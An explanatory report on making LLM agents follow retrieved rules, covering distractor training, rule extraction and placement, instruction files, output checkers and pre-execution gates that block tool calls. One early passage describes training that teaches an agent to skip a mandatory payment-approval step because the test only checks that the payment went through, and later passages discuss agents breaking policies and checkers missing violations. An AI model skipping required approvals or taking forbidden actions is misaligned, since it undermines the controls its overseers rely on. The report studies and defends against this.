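The trained agent opened far fewer skills on the household tasks but more on the function-calling tasks, so it did not simply learn to avoid skills. That matters for a model such as GPT-5.4, which often failed to load a skill it needed. Better decisions about skills may not explain the whole improvement, because on both sets of tasks the success rate also rose in runs where the agent opened no skill. The training may have improved the agent's work in general.

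The preference for shorter runs is a problem for mandatory procedures. Suppose a skill requires the agent to get approval before it makes a payment, but the test checks only whether the payment went through. Runs with and without approval both pass, and the run without it is shorter, so the agent learns to skip the skill. This kind of training is safe for mandatory procedures only if a run that violates one counts as a failure.

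### Training the reader to ignore distractors

A developer can train the reader to answer correctly despite distractors instead of removing them. This requires a model whose weights the developer can change and training examples that contain strong distractors.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues trained two small Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the examples contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages they could find or generate. The other half contained only distracting passages. They found some of the distracting passages by subtracting the correct answer's embedding from the question's and searching with the result, which favours text that is on topic but lacks the answer.

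They report gains of up to 7.5% over models trained on ordinary search results. The table shows where the gains came from for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Passages used in training | Natural Questions, relevant passage present | Natural Questions, none present | TriviaQA, relevant passage present | TriviaQA, none present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 86.4% | 39.8% |
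| Ordinary search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Reranked search results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 87.5% | 58.4% |
| Most distracting passages | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.0% | 68.9% |

The advantage came entirely from questions with no relevant passage, which the model had to answer from information stored in its weights. When a relevant passage was present, training on the most distracting passages worked slightly worse than training on ordinary search results. The smaller model showed the same pattern on Natural Questions but improved in both situations on TriviaQA.

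Context distraction, however, occurs when the needed item is in the context. A company's internal rules are also not in a model's training data, so training the model to rely on what it has already learned would not help it follow them.

Kachuee and colleagues' PrismRAG method always includes the relevant passage in its distractor examples. To make the distractor, a language model copies the passage, changes names, places or dates, and rewords the question so that both passages seem to answer it. About 2,600 of the 10,300 training examples are of this kind. The rest train the model to plan its reasoning before it answers.

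Across 12 question-answering benchmarks, PrismRAG raised the average score of Llama-3.1-70B from 78.4% to 83.8%, a gain that reflects both kinds of training. The score rose on eight benchmarks, including one on technical support, where it went from 58% to 82%, and stayed the same on two. It fell from 83% to 71% on FinQA, which asks about financial reports, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA. Eleven of the benchmarks had only 100 questions each, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a developer should check for losses like the one on FinQA.

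Two training experiments from 2026 also reduced distraction. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for picking out useful information, and Su, Xu and colleagues trained models to ignore stray remarks.

None of the four studies measured whether a trained reader follows retrieved rules better, and the training could make compliance worse. In the question-answering examples, a distractor is a passage that does not contain the answer to the question. By that standard, Marcus's remark about rate limits is a distractor, because it does not explain how to build a password endpoint. Su, Xu and colleagues' model learned to ignore passing remarks in reference text, so it might also ignore his rule, which he stated in passing.

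A training set for rule compliance would need examples in which the request never mentions the rule, the context contains both the rule and similar material that doesn't apply, and the reward depends on following the rule. It would also need examples in which a remark looks like a rule but doesn't apply. Without these, the reader model may learn to obey every instruction it finds.

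## Presenting the rule and checking the output

A developer can also leave the retrieved material as it is and make the rule easier to notice. If the reader still breaks the rule, a check can catch the violation before the work reaches anyone.

### Moving retrieved rules to the top

Liu and colleagues tried this with BRIDGE, the memory system in Marcus's case. After the search, they used one extra call to GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the reader, to go through the notes on the ten retrieved chunks and list up to six standing rules the user had set for future work. The system put this list at the top of the context, with a header instructing the reader to apply the rules even though the request did not mention them. The rest of the context stayed the same.

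Any second pass over the notes might help, whatever its purpose. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the same model summarised the same notes in up to six bullet points, and they put this summary in the same place.

| Top of the context | Compliance, original test | Compliance, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 52.6% (10 of 19) | 42.1% (8 of 19) |
| General summary | 40.0% (8 of 20) | 66.7% (12 of 18) |
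| Standing rules | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 78.9% (15 of 19) |

With the list of rules, the reader complied in all but one of the scored scenarios, and Marcus's endpoint got its rate limit. This is a gain of 42 points over the 52.6% baseline from the same run. BRIDGE's score varies between runs, so using the 35% from the main results as the baseline would inflate the gain to 60 points. The extra call can't explain the gain by itself, because the summary did no better than adding nothing on the original test.

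The evidence is weaker at the hardest level, where the history has 24 conversations, many of them on topics close to the rule. The general summary raised compliance by about 25 points at this level. The list of rules did 12 points better than the summary, but with so few scenarios the margin of error on that difference is about 28 points. Some of the remaining failures may also have come from the search rather than the presentation, because the search sometimes missed the rule.

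The control is also flawed because the header above the summary only labeled the items as key points, while the header above the rules included an instruction to apply them. BRIDGE's standing instructions already included this in both cases, but repeating it right above the rules may have helped. The experiment shows that the combination of extraction, position and header works, but not how much each part contributes.

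The reader could apply a rule once it was easy to find, even with the competing conversations still in the context. As in a replay, this doesn't show whether those conversations had distracted the reader before.

The list added only about 900 characters per request, and BRIDGE remained strong on demonstrated patterns. The reader satisfied 81 requirements in the procedures test, down from 83, and 62 in the coding conventions test, the same as before.

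Gathering scattered instructions in one place has helped elsewhere. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment called MMMT-IF, in which users gave as many as six instructions over a long conversation. When all of them were repeated at the end of the input, the share that models followed rose by 22.3 points, as measured by a program. Liu and colleagues put the reminder first instead, so a developer should try both positions.

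### Rewriting corrections as rules

BRIDGE makes a new list for every request. A system can instead turn a remark into a rule when it stores the remark, and decide in advance when the agent should see that rule. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes one such system, forge_dc, which learns from users' corrections and failed tool calls.

In one of their examples, a security analyst tells an agent to scan cloud storage folders with the "recursive" option, which includes subfolders. The table shows how that correction moves through the system, though the wording of the rule is invented.

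| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw remark | "Use the recursive option when scanning storage folders," in the middle of a conversation |
| Imperative rule | RULE: When you scan a storage folder, always use the recursive option. |
| Trigger | The point just before the scan that went wrong |
| Delivery | In the system prompt for the next model call, once the agent's work so far resembles the trigger |

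The system searches for triggers again between tool calls, using the request and all the tool results so far. It can therefore present a rule that depends on a tool's result when that result arrives.

Other rules have no such moment. For example, a user might want "USD" next to every amount of money, and a similarity search would tend to miss that rule. forge_dc labels it a formatting rule and, before the agent starts, supplies it in an invented exchange between user and assistant at the beginning of the conversation.

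#### The DC-Bench results

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built a benchmark, DC-Bench, to compare forge_dc with four simpler designs. Its 71 scenarios cover financial analysis and customer support. In each one, the memory system receives records of an agent's work on one company, including any corrections. The agent then gets a task about another company and has to apply what the system learned, because repeating the old answer won't work. The tools return fixed results, so the evidence is the same for every design.

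The agent was Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4 graded each result against a list of three to eight weighted criteria, and programs checked fixed requirements, such as which tools the agent called. A result that failed any of the programs' checks scored zero. The compliance figures below are averages over five runs of every scenario.

| Design | What changed from the row above | Compliance | Tokens added per request |
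|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 10% | – |
| Raw chunks | Ordinary retrieval from records of past work | 55% | 1,705 |
| Annotated chunks | Labels on corrections, less filler, and figures on how often users corrected each action | 63% | 1,063 |
| Graph | Links between people, subjects and steps, a new ranking, and further searches after tool calls | 70% | 1,651 |
| Graph with self-assessment | Rules that a second model derives from failed tool calls, under a "mandatory" heading | 82% | 1,641 |
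| forge_dc | Corrections rewritten as rules, conflicts resolved, and delivery by trigger | 95% | 159 |

Presentation explains at most part of the rise from 55% to 95%. In the step from 70% to 82%, 11 of the 12 points came from ten scenarios in which the agent had to learn from its own failed tool calls. The average score on those scenarios rose from 0% to 78%. The earlier design never extracted these lessons, so the gain came from adding new rules rather than presenting old ones better.

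The last step, from 82% to 95%, comes closest to testing presentation, and it improved eight of the nine groups of scenarios. But it changed the wording, the timing and the handling of conflicts at the same time. It also cut the added text by about 90%, which may have removed distractors.

Another test puts the original conversation directly in the agent's context, so search can't miss a correction. On 54 scenarios, the agent complied 69% of the time with the conversation alone and 90% when forge_dc's rules were added. On the ten scenarios about learning from failed tool calls, it scored 0% with the conversation alone and more than 80% with the rules. If all ten were among the 54, they would account for at least 15 points of the 21-point gain, and rewriting corrections that were already in context would account for about six at most.

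Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow rules more reliably than descriptions of past corrections. They noticed that agents using the fourth design followed the derived rules but often ignored raw corrections. However, even with ordinary retrieval, raw corrections produced 89% compliance in the scenarios that test simple recall. The form of the rule probably matters more when there are many corrections or they apply only under certain conditions. In a scenario with 100 corrections, ordinary retrieval scored 0%, the two graph designs 80% and forge_dc 100%.

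forge_dc scored between 93% and 97% with five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, so the result does not depend on Opus 4.7. It may depend on the benchmark, because the same team designed the scenarios, the grading criteria and all five memory systems.

The system would also need changes before it could help Marcus. It stores corrections and failures, but his remark about rate limits didn't correct anything the assistant had done.

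#### How to word a rule

Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule left forge_dc's scores flat or slightly lower on every model. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suggest that the model evaluates the reason and sometimes rejects the rule as a result.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found something similar when it tested twelve models on legal rules. When a regulation used strict wording ("requires") and there were no other incentives, most models complied every time. Compliance fell substantially when the text also stated the penalty for breaking the rule, and some models complied only when the wording was imperative. A developer should therefore write the rule as a command, including the conditions under which it applies, and keep the explanation in the store, where people can consult it.

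### Supplying rules with every request

If a rule is in the context every time, the search can't miss it. Coding agents commonly do this by loading a file of project instructions at the start of each session.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares two ways of giving agents the documentation for Next.js, its web framework. With a compressed index of the documentation always in the context, agents passed every test. With the documentation in skills, which the agent had to open, they passed at most 79%, even when instructed to use the skills. Without that instruction, the skills were no better than no documentation. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, Vercel partly attributes the result to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. This is a vendor's own test and covers reference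 material rather than rules, but a rule that an agent has to decide to open has the same weakness.

As a configuration file grows, the agent may overlook instructions in it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The file included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence is good evidence that the agent followed the instruction.

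File length had no detectable effect between 25 and 500 lines, and neither did the position of the instruction, the number of files or a contradictory instruction in a second file. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a 15-point drop from a longer file, but it had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point drop. Any effect might also be larger for a rule that requires more judgement than adding a comment.

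Following many rules at once is a different problem. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set features such as the length, the first word and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a response obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
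|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because every added rule is another chance to fail. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as each of ten, it would have obeyed all 40 in about 77% of responses (0.938⁴), not 24%. The model therefore followed each rule less reliably as more were added. This may be partly because the rules interfere with each other, since an essay of fixed length has limited room for required words.

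Kutomanov avoids that problem by using rules that can't conflict. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could apply up to about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text had the highest density of words to replace, it could apply only about 18 or 19.

These results are compatible with McMillan's. In his files, only one instruction was being tested and most of the added text was background, whereas Eliav's essays had to satisfy every rule. Zhou and colleagues' agents also did no worse with 29 written rules than with only the relevant ones. Developers should therefore worry more about how many rules apply to the same piece of work than about the length of the list.

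The best place for the list of rules depends on the model. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance with individual rules by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 points. Formatting the list in markdown rather than plain text made little consistent difference.

An agent can become less likely to follow a rule as it works, even if the rule is present from the start. In McMillan's sessions, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At a steady rate, an agent that started at 95% compliance would be at about 89% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. The decline is still a reason to repeat an important rule just before the step it governs, as forge_dc does, rather than state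 it only at the start.

It makes sense to supply a rule every time if it applies to most of the work, or if a search is unlikely to find it and breaking it has serious consequences. The purchasing company's rule about cost centres meets both conditions. Rules for rare situations can stay in the store, each with a description of when it applies.

### Checking the finished work

Checking the output also works when nobody knows why the reader ignored a rule. The check should take its rules from the full store or a separate list of mandatory rules, not from the search results for that request, because any rule the search missed would also be missing from the check.

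#### Tests by program

A deterministic test is a program that always gives the same result on the same output. McMillan's program parsed the code, found every new or changed function and checked the first line of each. For Marcus, a program could list the public endpoints and confirm that each one has the rate-limiting middleware, or send a burst of requests and check whether the server starts to refuse them. Searching the response for the words "rate limiting" would not be enough, because that test would have passed the answer that only recommended a limit in its closing notes.

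A test that checks only visible content can be precise and still miss most violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an action looks harmless but breaks a policy because of facts outside the agent's context. A filter that scanned visible content for signs of a leak raised few false alarms but caught only 37% to 44% of the violations. Another checker in the study raised five false alarms in 599 records of agents' actions and missed 37 violations.

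Putting the policy in the prompt reduced violations in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. That still left 122 violations in 300 cases, so the output check is needed as well as the prompt.

#### A second model as the checker

Many rules are too loose for a program to check. Whether a reply reminds the customer about payment-card security, for example, depends on the reply's meaning. A developer can instead give a second model only the rule and the output, and ask whether the output complies. The other retrieved material can't distract this model because it isn't in the model's context. But the model also lacks facts recorded elsewhere, such as whether a manager approved a payment, and it may need the original request to determine whether the rule applies.

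The graders in Liu and colleagues' tests did almost exactly this kind of check, and were given the request, the rule and the response. GPT-5's verdicts matched 90.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's "applied" verdicts but only 75.4% of its "violated" ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 87.6% and 62.2%. If Gemini's verdicts were all correct, GPT-5 missed about 25% of the violations and GPT-4.1-mini missed about 38%.

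Suppose a reader breaks a rule in 200 of 1,000 outputs. A checker that catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant outputs would catch 150 violations and miss 50. It would also flag 80 compliant outputs, so about a third of its 230 warnings would be false. At that rate, having a person review every warning may be practical, but automatically rejecting every flagged output would block many compliant ones.

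A model that checks output can be much too lenient when it judges many rules together. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), cited by Kutomanov, a model judged that 65.7% of responses followed all ten of their instructions, while a program put the figure at 21.3%. If the instructions were independent, those figures would correspond to about 96% and 86% compliance with each one, so modest leniency on single instructions would become a large error across ten. The study covers only simple instructions, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length, which a program can check more reliably anyway.

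Whole policies may be harder for models to judge. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) tested 13 ways of using a model to decide whether a user's request complies with a written policy, and the best accuracy was 55.11%. Judging a request differs from judging finished work, but the result is a reason to test a checker on labelled examples before relying on it. The examples should include violations that look compliant, such as a response that mentions the rule but doesn't follow it.

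If the check finds a violation, the system can return the output to the reader with the rule and ask for a correction. The system then needs to check the corrected version against the rule again and retest it on the task, because a correction can break something that worked.

### Blocking an action in advance

A check on finished work comes too late if the agent has already paid an invoice or sent an email. Rules about such actions need a gate, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks any that break a rule. In the simulated university, a gate could have stopped the agent from requesting the final pay until the system held a written authorisation from the right person.

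A policy clause that never becomes a rule has no gate, and an evaluation based on the same rules won't reveal the omission. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates automatically. The compiler extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections in an airline's policy and eight of the 12 in a retailer's.

Agents completed 47.6% of tasks on a single attempt with ten automatically compiled rules for the airline, and 42.8% with 16 handwritten rules. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points. These rates measure task success, not the share of violations that the gates stopped. The shorter set may have done better because it blocked less.

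What happens after a refusal also matters. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two designs with a baseline that only scores the agent afterwards. In one, the system blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. The other escalates after three violations of the same constraint and ends the run. The first design works as a well-timed reminder, so it suits a rule with legitimate exceptions. A rule such as the one on dismissals needs a block that stays in place even if the agent repeats the call.

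### When a prominent rule does not apply

Anything that makes a reader more likely to follow a rule also makes it more likely to follow the wrong one. Liu and colleagues warn that a memory that applies rules unprompted will also apply stale and mistaken ones, and recommend that users be able to see and delete its contents.

Their own method has this weakness. The extra call receives the notes but not the request, so it can't leave out rules that don't apply, and the header then contains an instruction to apply everything on the list. If Marcus asked for an endpoint that only internal services can reach, the reader might add an unwanted rate limit. The 94.7% doesn't reflect such mistakes, because the rule applied to every request in the test.

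DC-Bench includes a few such cases. In a scenario on "negative transfer", where a learned rule should not affect the new task, the agent scored 100% without any memory. It scored 40% with raw chunks, 0% with each of the next three designs and 100% with forge_dc. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report that forge_dc never made the agent fail a scenario it could pass without memory. But only about seven of the 71 scenarios were of that kind, so a developer would need many more to estimate how often rules affect tasks they shouldn't.

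Asking the model whether a rule applies is useful, but the answer has to change what the reader receives. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that for 76.2% of the wrong answers that matched a misapplied rule, the same model correctly judged the rule inapplicable when asked. The system should therefore ask in a separate call and remove the rule from the list if the answer is no. For a mandatory rule, a wrong "no" is itself a violation, so a program or a person should decide whether the rule applies where possible.

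Rules from different people can also conflict. If the person making the request has set a rule, forge_dc uses it. Otherwise, it uses the rule backed by the most corrections, or supplies neither if there is no majority. This works for preferences, such as which revenue figure an analyst likes to see, but it is dangerous for company policy, because an employee's own correction could outrank a control that finance put in place. Each stored rule should therefore record who has the authority to change it, when someone last confirmed it, and the conditions under which it applies.
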